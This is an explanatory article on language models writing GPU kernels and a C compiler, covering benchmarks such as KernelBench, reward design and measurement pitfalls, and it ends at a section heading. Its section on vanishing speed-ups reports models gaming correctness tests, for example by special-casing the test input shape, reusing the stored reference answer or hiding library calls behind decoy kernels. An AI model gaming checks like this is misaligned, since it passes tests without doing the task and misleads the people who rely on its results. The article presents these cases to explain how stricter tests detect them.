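# Will AI take over compilers, GPU kernels and assembly code, and would that speed up AI progress?

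## Low-level software and how its speed feeds into AI

Low-level software is the code that lies between a program and the chip that runs it. It includes compilers, which translate source code into instructions that a chip can run and usually make the code faster. It also includes GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip. Until recently specialists wrote nearly all of this code, but language models can now do part of the work. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, gave 56 single-operation problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them and beat the fastest standard version on 22. Some forecasters expect AI to write binaries directly, without a compiler, and a three-day port of Anthropic's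 Claude models to AMD's chips has added to the interest. Because AI models run on this software, people ask whether AI will take over the work and whether that would speed up AI progress.

### From one line of model code to the chip

PyTorch is a framework, a library in which researchers describe a model as a series of operations on large arrays and mostly ignore the chip. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is a set of 250 tasks in which a language model has to replace PyTorch code with faster code. Its sample task is the line `a + b`, where `a` and `b` are rows of 128 numbers.

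When the line runs, PyTorch normally looks up a ready-made kernel for addition and starts it on the GPU. Engineers at Meta and many outside contributors wrote the framework and many of its kernels. NVIDIA supplies others in libraries such as cuBLAS, for matrix multiplication, and cuDNN, for common neural-network operations. A researcher can also pass the whole model through PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, which merges neighbouring operations where it can and generates new kernels for them. These kernels are mostly written in Triton, a Python-based language with its own compiler.

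The kernel is the first layer where whoever writes the code has to think about the hardware. In the Stanford lab's sample, which a language model wrote in CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform), the program starts a block of 256 threads that all run the same few instructions. Each thread computes its position in the row and checks whether it is below 128. If it is, the thread adds the pair of numbers at that position and stores the sum. Half of the threads are past that point and do nothing.

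*Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of producing kernels before language models. Experts wrote them by hand in CUDA or with tools such as CUTLASS, a library of building blocks for matrix operations. Compilers such as Halide and TVM generated them from a description of the calculation and a schedule, which specifies how to split and order the work. Triton falls between the two. It takes over some of the memory handling, but a fast Triton kernel still needs careful tuning, according to *Kernel Foundry* (2026).

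The CUDA code then goes through two more translations. NVIDIA's compiler NVCC turns it into PTX, an assembly-like language one step above what the chip executes, and a second program, PTXAS, turns PTX into the chip's own instructions. Assembly code is the human-readable form of those instructions. Compilers produce almost all of it, and people write it by hand only where a few instructions determine the speed of a whole library. During translation, the compiler chooses which values to keep in the fastest storage and what order to issue the instructions in, using general rules that NVIDIA's engineers designed to work well across many different programs. Hardware engineers settled the design of the chip itself long before anyone wrote `a + b`.

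### Why kernels are hard to write

Adding 128 pairs of numbers is easy. Writing fast GPU code is harder, because a GPU can do arithmetic much faster than its main memory can supply the numbers.

NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), largely independent sections of the chip, each with 128 cores for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (NVIDIA, 2022). That makes 16,896 cores, plus separate units called tensor cores for matrix multiplication. The programmer has to split an operation into enough threads to keep all of these units busy. Threads in the same block run on the same SM, where they can exchange data and wait for one another with little delay. Coordination between blocks is slower and more limited.

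The memory comes in layers, and the fast layers are small. NVIDIA lists the H100 with 80 GB of main memory, which can deliver 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. A 50 MB cache on the chip automatically holds recently used data. Each SM also has its own shared memory, which the programmer fills and empties explicitly. NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide* gives its capacity as 228 KB per SM, which adds up to about 30 MB over the whole chip, less than a two-thousandth of main memory. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, gives its read rate as 128 bytes per clock cycle per SM. At the clock speed that the H100's peak arithmetic rate implies (about 2 GHz), this comes to roughly 33 TB per second across the chip, ten times the rate of main memory. The registers are closest to the arithmetic units, and a single thread can have at most 256 of them.

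A good kernel therefore brings a small tile of data onto the chip, does as much work on it as possible, and writes the result back once. A larger tile reduces accesses to main memory but uses more registers, and if they run out, the compiler spills values back into slow memory. If two threads access the same memory location in the wrong order, the result is wrong, perhaps only on some runs. The best design choices for one chip are often poor ones for the next, so Yu and colleagues describe kernel optimisation as work that does not scale.

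### The roofline: how fast a kernel could possibly run

In 2008 Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, proposed a simple upper bound on the speed of any kernel:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" means the number of arithmetic operations the kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. A kernel is memory-bound if this number is low, because memory limits its speed, and compute-bound if it is high, because the arithmetic units do. The crossover, which Williams and colleagues call the ridge point, is the peak arithmetic rate divided by memory bandwidth. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 peaks at 67 trillion operations per second, and its memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 67 / 3.35 = 20 operations per byte.

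Suppose a model takes a billion 32-bit numbers, doubles each one, adds 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. These operations are element-wise, meaning each output depends on one input. The array occupies 4 GB, far too much for the cache. If each operation has its own kernel, each kernel reads 4 GB and writes 4 GB, and performs one operation for every 8 bytes moved. The roofline is then min(67, 3.35 × 0.125), or 0.42 trillion operations per second. Fusing the three operations into one kernel instead lets each thread read a number, do all three steps while the number is in a register, and write only the final result.

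| | Main-memory traffic | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (operations per second) | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate kernels | 24 GB | 0.125 | 0.42 trillion | 7.2 ms |
| One fused kernel | 8 GB | 0.375 | 1.26 trillion | 2.4 ms |

Fusion makes the sequence three times faster without changing the arithmetic. It would give the same speedup on a newer chip. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second for its Rubin GPU, which would make both the fused and unfused versions nearly six times faster.

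Even a perfect fused kernel would raise utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the program uses, only from 0.6% to 1.9%, so low utilisation by itself does not show that a kernel is badly written. Agarwal and colleagues give a real example from training a model with 14.7 billion parameters. The step that updates the parameters has to move 6 bytes for each of them, or 88 GB in total. At the roughly 1.5 TB per second that their older A100 chips achieve, this should take 59 ms. They measured 56 ms, so rewriting that kernel can gain almost nothing.

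Large matrix multiplications, by contrast, are limited by the arithmetic units. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 1,365 operations per byte, if each matrix crosses the memory bus only once. The ridge point of a Rubin GPU for such numbers is only about 208 operations per byte (4,000 trillion operations per second divided by 19.2 TB per second). High utilisation is therefore possible, but achieving it takes a lot of skill.

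Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others in its input. The original FlashAttention kernel of 2022 fused the steps of attention so that the large intermediate results never went to main memory, but experts have had to redesign it for later chips. Kernels that use the matrix instructions of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, cannot run on its successor, Blackwell, which does not support them. Blackwell also doubled the speed of the matrix units per clock cycle but still computes only 16 exponentials per cycle in each streaming multiprocessor, and attention needs both operations. For a typical tile, Zadouri and colleagues calculate that Blackwell needs 1,024 cycles for matrix multiplication and 1,024 for exponentials. On Hopper, the same multiplications would have taken 2,048 cycles, long enough to compute the exponentials at the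 same time. Their new kernel, among other changes, computes some of the exponentials with a polynomial on other arithmetic units. On a B200, a Blackwell chip, it reaches up to 71% utilisation and runs up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own cuDNN and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version.

### What a faster kernel is worth to the whole system

A kernel is only one part of a program, and Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If a part takes a share s of the running time and becomes k times faster, then

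total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If one kernel takes 20% of a training run's time and someone makes it twice as fast, the whole run becomes 1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would be only 1.25 times as fast.

Reports of impressive kernels usually give k and leave out s. Agarwal and colleagues measured s for seven workloads on A100s. They counted the time in cuBLAS matrix multiplications, FlashAttention and cuDNN convolutions as already optimal, and asked how much of the rest AI-written kernels could address. For language models the answer was between 8.9% and 16.8% of the running time, with the lowest figure for the largest model, at 70 billion parameters. For a recommender model, of the kind that ranks products or posts, it went up to 58.2%. They then allowed for how often the AI had beaten the existing kernels and by how much, and projected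 an overall gain of 8.6% for the recommender and 1.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. (The 1.3% seems if anything generous. It comes out only with the success rate and typical gain that they measured on recommender kernels; the lower rates they had first carried over from general kernels give about 0.6%.)

The possible gain for language models therefore looks tiny if the "already optimal" label is right, but there is reason to doubt it. Zadouri and colleagues beat cuDNN's attention kernel on a newer chip, and Yu and colleagues list a system called CUDA-L2 whose developers report gains over cuBLAS on the workloads they tested. The label also fits the A100 better than most chips, because engineers have been tuning code for it since 2020. The 70-billion-parameter model spends 85.9% of its time in kernels with that label. If AI made those kernels just 5% faster, Amdahl's law gives a total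 gain of 4.3%, over three times what Agarwal and colleagues project from everything else. The gain for language models thus depends mostly on whether AI can improve the few kernels on which experts have already spent years.

A gain of a few percent is still worthwhile when a company runs very large numbers of GPUs, since the same chips and electricity can then train a bigger model or serve more users. Kernels also affect AI progress by influencing how quickly researchers can test new designs. The Stanford lab gives the hypothetical example of a researcher whose new attention mechanism should improve efficiency by 30%. Her PyTorch prototype runs five times slower than ordinary attention because it lacks a tuned kernel, and she needs to spend weeks writing one to find out whether the idea works. This problem is common. Established designs have good kernels partly because they are established,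 and some better designs may have failed to catch on because they lacked one. Agarwal and colleagues profiled only models from families that were already established, so their results don't capture this effect.

### Why the work suits automated search, and where testing fails

Kernels, unlike most software, are easy to score automatically, because a program can run the new kernel, compare its output with that of the original, and time both. Profilers, the tools that record where a kernel spends its time, also show whether memory or arithmetic limits its speed. An agent (a language model that runs tools, reads the results and continues by itself) can use this information in its next attempt. With a reliable automatic check, repeated attempts help even if the model learns nothing from the earlier ones. In earlier work by the Stanford lab, a language model solved 15.9% of a set of software-repair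 tasks with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250.

People automated part of this search long before language models. In autotuning, a programmer writes a kernel with some choices left open, such as the tile size, and a program tries many combinations and keeps the fastest. Williams and colleagues used autotuned kernels in 2008. NVIDIA's CompileIQ now lets users tune the compiler's hidden settings for one kernel at a time. It measures many combinations of settings, keeps the best, mutates and recombines them, and repeats the process. NVIDIA reports gains of up to 15% at Meta, which is a vendor's figure and a best case.

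An autotuner can only choose among options that somebody wrote down. It could pick a tile size for attention, but it could not have come up with the polynomial for the exponentials. Agarwal and colleagues' results give some idea of the difference between tuning a kernel and restructuring it. An exhaustive search over 12 tile settings for nine AI-written kernels improved their combined speed by 1.2%. Their largest verified gain on recommender kernels, 6.9 times, came when GPT-5.6 replaced eight separate kernels, and a ninth step that joined their outputs, with one kernel that performed all eight table lookups and put the results directly in place.

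The correctness test is the weak point. It has to allow some error, because computers round numbers and a kernel that adds them in a different order gives slightly different results. It can also try only a few inputs. *KernelBench* accepts a kernel if its output is close enough on five sets of random numbers, all of the same shape. A kernel that passes could still fail on other shapes or extreme values, or when its threads run in a different order.

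The error tolerance can also let wrong kernels pass. One of the benchmark's problems is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry is about 0.0000025, but the test on 16-bit numbers allows errors of 0.01, so an output of all zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that two of their own kernels had passed this way. One applied softmax to short pieces of each row, so that each row added up to 384, and the team believed for two days that it was their best result. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored a speed-up of 283 times. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a test without doing the task the test was meant to measure, and it does not require any intention to cheat. A search that keeps the fastest kernels that pass will tend to find such gaps, because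 skipping work makes a kernel faster. Better tests close the known gaps, for instance by checking that each softmax row adds up to 1, but only a mathematical proof covers every input.

### Four degrees of taking over

"AI writes kernels" can mean quite different things depending on who decides that the code is good enough to use. Four degrees are useful for comparing cases:

1. AI drafts and people rewrite. The engineer gets ideas and a first version, and remains the author of what goes into use.
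2. AI writes and people approve. An engineer reads the finished code and accepts or rejects it, so the amount of code is limited by how much people can review.
3. AI writes and automatic checks approve. Nobody reads most of the code, and its reliability depends on the tests, which people may still have written.
4. AI also decides what to build and maintains it. It picks the kernel that is worth improving, and repairs the code when the model or the chip changes.

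The scale is separate from how fast the code runs. A model's mediocre kernel can go into service without anyone reading it, even though an engineer might rewrite every line of a record-breaking one before release.

Real systems often fall between two degrees. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's entry in a kernel-writing contest on B200 chips. Coding agents wrote the candidates, and a harness (the program around an agent that gives it tasks, tools, tests and limits) compiled them, checked their output and timed them. Automatic approval worked well enough to use in this contest, which puts the system at the third degree for approval, but people had written the constraints, the profiling procedures and the rules for promoting a candidate. Across the operations the team evaluated, kernels were faster when experts had suggested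 directions and supplied good reference code than when the agents had worked on their own.

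## How well AI writes GPU kernels: the benchmarks and their errors

Most of the evidence on AI-written kernels comes from benchmarks, and many of these build on *KernelBench*, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published in February 2025. Its 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer would fuse (Level 2), and 50 whole model architectures (Level 3). The language model selects which parts of the PyTorch code to rewrite.

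### Counting kernels that are both correct and fast

The lab's score is fast_p, the share of tasks for which the new code is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline, the existing code that it has to beat:

fast_p = (tasks with correct code and a speed-up above p) / (all tasks)

With p = 0, this is simply the share of correct kernels. With p = 1, it is the share that are correct and also faster than the baseline. For five invented kernels it works out like this:

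| Kernel | Correct? | Speed-up | Counts for fast_0 | Counts for fast_1 | Counts for fast_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | 1.2 | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| E | no | 5.0 | no | no | no |
| Score | | | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Kernel E is the fastest of the five but adds nothing to any score, because its output is wrong.

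A drawback of fast_1 is that it counts a kernel that is 1% faster as much as one that is ten times faster. Many researchers therefore report an average speed-up, usually the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n speed-ups), in which a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it cancel out. Depending on how researchers count slow and failed kernels, the same five kernels in the table can look 29% faster than the baseline or 10% slower. The average over the four correct kernels is 1.04. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counts slow and failed kernels as 1, since a user would just keep the original code. This raises the average over all five to 1.29. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed kernel as 0.5, which gives 0.90.

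The first *KernelBench* results were poor. With one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of Level 1, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3, or just under 20% of all tasks. OpenAI's o1 reached 16%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, stayed below 4%. Much of the code was wrong. The lab suspected that the models had been trained on too little CUDA, which makes up only 0.073% of a widely used collection of open-source code. None of the kernels the lab examined successfully used the tensor cores.

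A few kernels were clever, though. One task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. PyTorch performed the full multiplication, while the model's kernel just multiplied each row by the matching diagonal entry and ran 13 times as fast.

### More attempts, more money, better scores

METR thought these scores understated what the models could do. The Stanford lab had spent less than a dollar per problem and given the models little help, while a fast kernel can be worth far more than that to anyone who runs it often. METR first cleaned up the benchmark by dropping 45 of its 250 tasks, including some whose output barely depends on the input, since a program can pass those by storing the answer. It then added 14 harder tasks from recent work, including DeepSeek-V3, and ran everything on a single H100.

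METR's agent makes eight attempts at a problem in parallel. Whenever one finishes, the program picks a starting point from the original code and the attempts so far, based on their speed, and asks the language model to improve on it. Most models got 300 attempts per problem in this way, at a cost of up to $35. (o1 got only 40, because it was eight times as expensive.)

The best kernels from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 combined were on average 1.81 times as fast as the original code, compared with 1.05 times for the best of the same models' original *KernelBench* attempts. Since the models had not changed, the gain came from the search, better prompts and extra spending. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81 times on its own, and the best kernels from all the models combined reached 2.01 times. The speedup was still rising after 200 to 300 attempts, so these figures probably understate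 what the models of early 2025 could do.

METR also calculated that having o3-mini optimise a plain PyTorch model saves money if the model will run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, which is only worth paying for code that runs for much longer. So AI-written kernels could first be used in small projects for which nobody would have hired an expert.

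These results did not persuade METR that AI could do the experts' job. The tasks start from simple PyTorch code, while a large AI company starts from code that its engineers have already tuned. METR guessed that such companies spend around five engineer-years on fast serving code for each new model architecture. METR's agents also failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints.

### From repeated sampling to reinforcement learning

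The simplest way to use more computing power is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times, testing every answer and keeping the fastest correct one. On Level 2 of *KernelBench*, DeepSeek V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of tasks with one attempt and 37% with 100. Repeated sampling only helps if the model has some chance of success on each attempt. For 34 variants of convolution, an operation common in image models, DeepSeek V3 produced no correct kernel in 100 attempts.

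In revision, the model sees its previous kernel and the results of running it. The Stanford lab gave DeepSeek R1 ten rounds of this on Level 2 and varied the feedback. With only its own earlier code, R1's score rose from 36% to 44%. Adding compiler errors and test results raised it to 62%, and adding profiler timings raised it to 72%. Error messages help most with code that does not run. They help less when a kernel runs but gives wrong numbers, because a message that the output differs does not show where the mistake is.

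Evolutionary search combines the two methods. The program keeps a collection of kernels, chooses faster ones more often as parents, has the model alter or merge them, and tests the results. METR's agent is a basic version of this. Revision can get stuck because it follows a single line of versions, while evolutionary search can continue from other kernels in the collection.

All of these methods leave the language model as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that it writes better kernels on later problems too. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, applied it to Seed1.6, a general model from ByteDance with 230 billion parameters. Their procedure was roughly this:

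1. They collected operations from two public libraries and had a language model chain up to five of them into new tasks. They kept 6,000 tasks that ran reliably, gave varied outputs and took between 1 and 100 milliseconds, and removed any that looked too similar to *KernelBench*.
2. For each task, the model worked as an agent. It profiled the PyTorch code, wrote CUDA kernels, compiled and tested them, and revised them, for up to 150 turns.
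3. A program gave the result a reward of −1 if it was wrong, 1 if it was correct, 2 if it also cut the running time of ordinary PyTorch by more than 5%, and 3 if it cut that of torch.compile by more than 5% as well.
4. A second network, the critic, estimated what reward to expect at each point. The training algorithm made choices that led to better results than expected more likely and the others less likely, but limited how far one update could shift the probability of any choice.

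Suppose ordinary PyTorch takes 10 ms on some task and torch.compile takes 6 ms. A correct kernel that takes 5.9 ms gets a reward of 2, because it improves on torch.compile by less than 5%. A kernel that takes 5 ms gets 3, as does one that takes 1 ms. The 1 ms kernel gets no extra reward because some tasks allow enormous speed-ups with little effort, and these tasks dominate the training if the reward is the speed-up itself. When Dai and colleagues used the speed-up as the reward, the trained model beat torch.compile on 60.4% of *KernelBench* tasks, compared with 96.8% under the stepped reward.

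Dai and colleagues' first training run collapsed after 17 steps. They traced the problem to how rare CUDA is in the model's original training data, at less than 0.01%. The model therefore gives many pieces of CUDA code a tiny probability, perhaps one in a billion. The training algorithm divides each piece's new probability by its old one. When both are that small, a rounding difference between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can severely distort the ratio. Dai and colleagues solved this by adding a warm-up, in which they trained the model first on single answers and then on its own successful agent sessions. They also trained the critic on recorded sessions before using it to guide the model's training. Training then stayed stable for the full 150 steps.

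Dai and colleagues report in their March 2026 abstract that the trained model beat torch.compile on 100%, 100% and 92% of tasks at the three levels. Their detailed results give 97%, 100% and 90%, which fits the overall figure of 96.8%. On average, the model's code ran 2.11 times as fast as torch.compile's. In the same agent setup, Seed1.6 beat torch.compile on 27.2% of tasks before the training, Claude Opus 4.5 on 66.4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 69.6%. Training on this one skill took a fairly weak model past the best general models of late 2025.

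### Speed-ups that disappeared on inspection

All of these methods are prone to reward hacking. The best-known case is from February 2025, the same month as *KernelBench*, when the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system for finding fast kernels. Sakana AI said one of its kernels was 150 times faster than the original, but a user on X timed it and found it three times slower. Dai and colleagues cite this case when they explain the safeguards in their own system. Later in 2025, the six researchers behind the AI CUDA Engineer published robust-kbench, a benchmark with stricter checks.

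METR found a similar problem when it read its agents' solutions by hand. One kernel was implausibly fast. It had apparently received memory that still held the reference code's correct answer, so it could return that answer without computing anything. METR's automatic checks had not detected this.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that newer models write such shortcuts explicitly into their code. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *KernelBench* tests it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the right answer is the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it has exactly the shape used in the test. This passed as correct, with a speed-up of 374 times. For any other shape, the code runs a proper ReLU kernel, so a tester who varied only the shapes would have found nothing wrong.

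Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the input shapes and changed the values. Besides the original input, their hidden tests use the same input multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The first can cause overflow, the second exposes calculations that go wrong near zero, and the third catches kernels that assume positive numbers. The inputs multiplied by −1 caught the most failures. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that passed the tests and beat the baseline. They agreed that six were suspicious, and four of those were real cheats. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt and had those kernels generated again, the new versions contained no cheats.

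Another trick is to call an existing library function and add a custom kernel just for show. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) detects this by running the submission once, then again with its kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output is the same, the original kernel wasn't computing it. This test and the benchmark's other checks caught 30 shortcuts in the runs where each model had five attempts per problem.

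Timing is also easy to get wrong. The ReLU task in the original *KernelBench* took only 0.013 ms, so fixed overhead such as starting the kernel can outweigh any difference in how well the kernel is written. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, made the task large enough to take 6.97 ms. Timing errors can also hide real gains. Agarwal and colleagues once retracted a real speed-up because their timing program paused between trials and the GPU lowered its clock speed during the pauses.

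### Which PyTorch to beat

The baseline can matter even more than cheating. *KernelBench* uses 32-bit numbers, and PyTorch by default multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's ordinary cores. One line of code switches on TF32, a mode that rounds the numbers slightly and sends them to the tensor cores, which can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster. If the baseline leaves TF32 off, a model can beat it by switching TF32 on and calling the same NVIDIA library that PyTorch would have called.

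In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on an H200 with TF32 switched on in the baseline. Each model wrote five kernels for every problem, and only the fastest correct one counted. Under the original *KernelBench* rules, GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speed-up of 1.43 times. It was still the best with the stronger baseline and the hidden inputs, but its average fell to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed at 0.80, and the other five models ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.60.

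At Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions take most of the time, the change of baseline explains almost the whole drop. Using TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only to 0.85. At Level 1, where many operations are simple enough to fake, the hidden inputs alone lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

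Despite the average of 0.88, GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, so an engineer who kept PyTorch's version for the rest would gain speed overall. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. In that test, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed at Level 2, mainly by fusing operations. This may be the more relevant number, since AI models now do most of their arithmetic with 16 bits or fewer, although the test allows errors ten times larger in that format.

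Memory use also matters, because a faster kernel that needs more memory may force a company to process fewer requests at once, which can cancel the speed gain. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more peak memory than PyTorch. The model saved memory on 82% of Level 1 problems, but on only 36% of Level 3 problems, which are complete architectures.

The experiment that fell to 0.88 and the *CUDA Agent* experiment measured different things, so the first result doesn't refute the second. Zhang and colleagues' models received no error messages or timings. Dai and colleagues' model had up to 200 turns with a compiler and a profiler, and when they trained a version that had to answer in one turn, it beat torch.compile on only 14.1% of tasks. Dai and colleagues' baseline was also tougher in one respect, because torch.compile fuses operations and the ordinary PyTorch that Zhang and colleagues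 used does not. However, Dai and colleagues tested correctness with five random inputs, as in the original *KernelBench*, so they could have missed shortcuts like the one for ReLU. Their speedup would also be inflated if they ran torch.compile without TF32. It is plausible that trained agents can beat a compiler, but the 2.11-times speedup needs to be checked with hidden inputs and TF32 before anyone relies on it.

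### Vendor libraries, other chips and whole systems

Even the stronger PyTorch baseline includes many operations that nobody tuned very hard. Zang and colleagues looked at harder competition. They took 110 operations from PyTorch, 50 from vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and 50 from NVIDIA's cuBLAS. The AI systems had to write Triton kernels for an A100 and had 30 minutes for each operation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved the most with the Claude Opus 4.6 model:

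| Source of the operation | Correct | Average speed of correct kernels, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 0.86 |
| vLLM | 68% | 1.02 |
| cuBLAS | 94% | 0.51 |
| All 210 | 87% | 0.78 |

The vLLM operations were the hardest to get right, because they have unusual rules about inputs and memory that the agent has to reconstruct from a short description. The agent's correct versions ran about as fast as the originals. The cuBLAS routines have simple definitions, so the agent easily wrote correct code for them, but it ran at half the speed of NVIDIA's. No system in the study averaged more than 0.80 times the speed of cuBLAS, and the one that reached 0.80 solved only 30% of the routines. Matrix multiplication takes up much of a language model's running time, so the cuBLAS result matters most for AI progress. That result is limited because half an hour is a short time, Triton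 gives less control than CUDA, and Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models.

Strong results on NVIDIA chips also did not carry over reliably to other chips. AutoKernel, an agent built for kernel work, solved 87% of the PyTorch operations on NVIDIA's chip but only 25% on one from Iluvatar CoreX. It used the Triton language in both cases, so the difference comes from the chip and the software around it. Models are trained on far less code for such chips, and the tools that translate and profile that code are less mature. Specialised agents also used an average of five million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for each operation they solved.

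Giving an agent more turns does not always produce faster kernels. Zhang and colleagues report that in KernelBenchX, another 2026 benchmark, revision often repaired a kernel without making it faster, and success depended heavily on the type of operation.

*KernelBench* and most of its successors also time kernels in isolation. *FastKernels* (2026) tested AI-written kernels in complete systems that run models on B200 chips. Kernels that were up to 6.6 times faster in isolation made the whole system at most 1.25 times faster. Amdahl's law alone would explain this gap if the kernels took about a quarter of the running time. More worryingly, only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the full system without changes. The isolated tests also misranked the agents, placing Claude Code ahead of an agent called KDA, which scored three times as high in the full evaluation.

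### Against expert code

AI does best on the newest of these benchmarks, from October 2026. Li and colleagues chose 26 tasks for which experts had written good kernels, in projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention. Much of the speed in these tasks comes from a clever design. Each model attempted every task twice on a B200, with 350 turns per attempt, once with only the task description and once with added hints that explained the experts' design in words, without their code. The hints covered the algorithm, the movement of data through memory, and low-level techniques such as overlapping memory transfers with arithmetic.

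One of the tasks comes from Muon, an optimiser, which is the part of a training program that calculates how to change the model's parameters. Muon starts from a large matrix X, in one case 4,096 × 11,008, and transforms it in five steps. Each step calculates a smaller square matrix R = XXᵀ and then replaces X with PX, where

P = aI + bR + cR²

Here a, b and c are given numbers that change from step to step, and I is the identity matrix. A program that follows this description literally needs two multiplications involving the large matrix at every step, one to obtain R and one to update X, which makes ten in all.

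The experts noticed that X need not change at every step. If the new X is PX, then the new R is PXXᵀPᵀ, which equals PRPᵀ, a product of small matrices. The program can therefore update R without changing X, multiply the successive P matrices into one matrix Q, and apply Q to X at the end. Rounding errors would build up over five steps, so the experts apply Q after the second step, recalculate R from the new X, and continue. This takes four large multiplications instead of ten, plus some extra small ones.

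The Muon task also shows a problem with using the roofline to score kernels. Some of the AI-written Muon kernels ran faster than the theoretical limit for the PyTorch version because they did less arithmetic. That limit applies to only one way of doing the calculation, so Li and colleagues decided not to report scores based on it.

They set the score of 1 at the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote without hints, and took the average over all tasks:

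| Code | Score without hints | Score with hints | Share of expert speed, without and with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 | 115%, 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 59%, 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 | 56%, 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 51%, 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 50%, 59% |
| Experts | 2.33 | | 100% |
| Plain PyTorch | 0.056 | | 2% |

The experts' code is about 40 times as fast as plain PyTorch on these tasks. If Li and colleagues had used PyTorch as the baseline, all five models would have looked excellent, and even Kimi K3 would have had an average speed-up of around 20 times. Without hints, four of the five reach only 50% to 59% of the experts' speed.

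The exception is GPT-6 Astra, which was correct on all 26 tasks and on average faster than the expert code even without hints. Only 20 months earlier, METR's agents could not adapt an existing attention kernel. But the experts' code has to work for many sizes, while the agents knew exactly which sizes Li and colleagues would time, and for Muon the rules explicitly allowed a separate kernel for each size. The expert code is also mostly public, so a model may have seen some of it in training. And the 26 tasks are a small sample, chosen from cases where experts had already found a better design.

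For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the hints closed most of the gap to the experts. These models can evidently write much faster code than they do unaided, and often lack the idea rather than the skill to carry it out. But even with hints, the models did not carry out the expert designs in full. An AI judge that saw the code but not its speed scored each kernel on this, and the average over the five models rose from 57 out of 100 without hints to 70 with them. Opus 4.8 cost about $24 per task without hints and $32 with them, which is modest compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

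Even Astra, the strongest model on this test, also gained from an expert's hints. All the hints together made its kernels 24% faster, and most of that gain came from the explanation of the algorithm. Astra could already work out much of the memory handling and low-level tuning for itself.

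## A C compiler written by sixteen AI agents

A compiler is a far larger program than a GPU kernel, and it has to handle source code that its makers have never seen. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for C, the language of Linux and much other low-level software. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. According to Carlini, the Claude C Compiler (CCC) can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000.

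Carlini let the agents write the compiler's code. He asked for an optimising compiler that would be compatible with GCC, the free compiler that normally builds Linux, and would use no outside code except Rust's standard library. He also made a few design decisions, such as including an intermediate representation (the form a program takes inside the compiler, between C and assembly code) that would allow several optimisation passes. The agents had no internet access. Carlini put most of his own effort into the harness, especially its tests.

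### The harness

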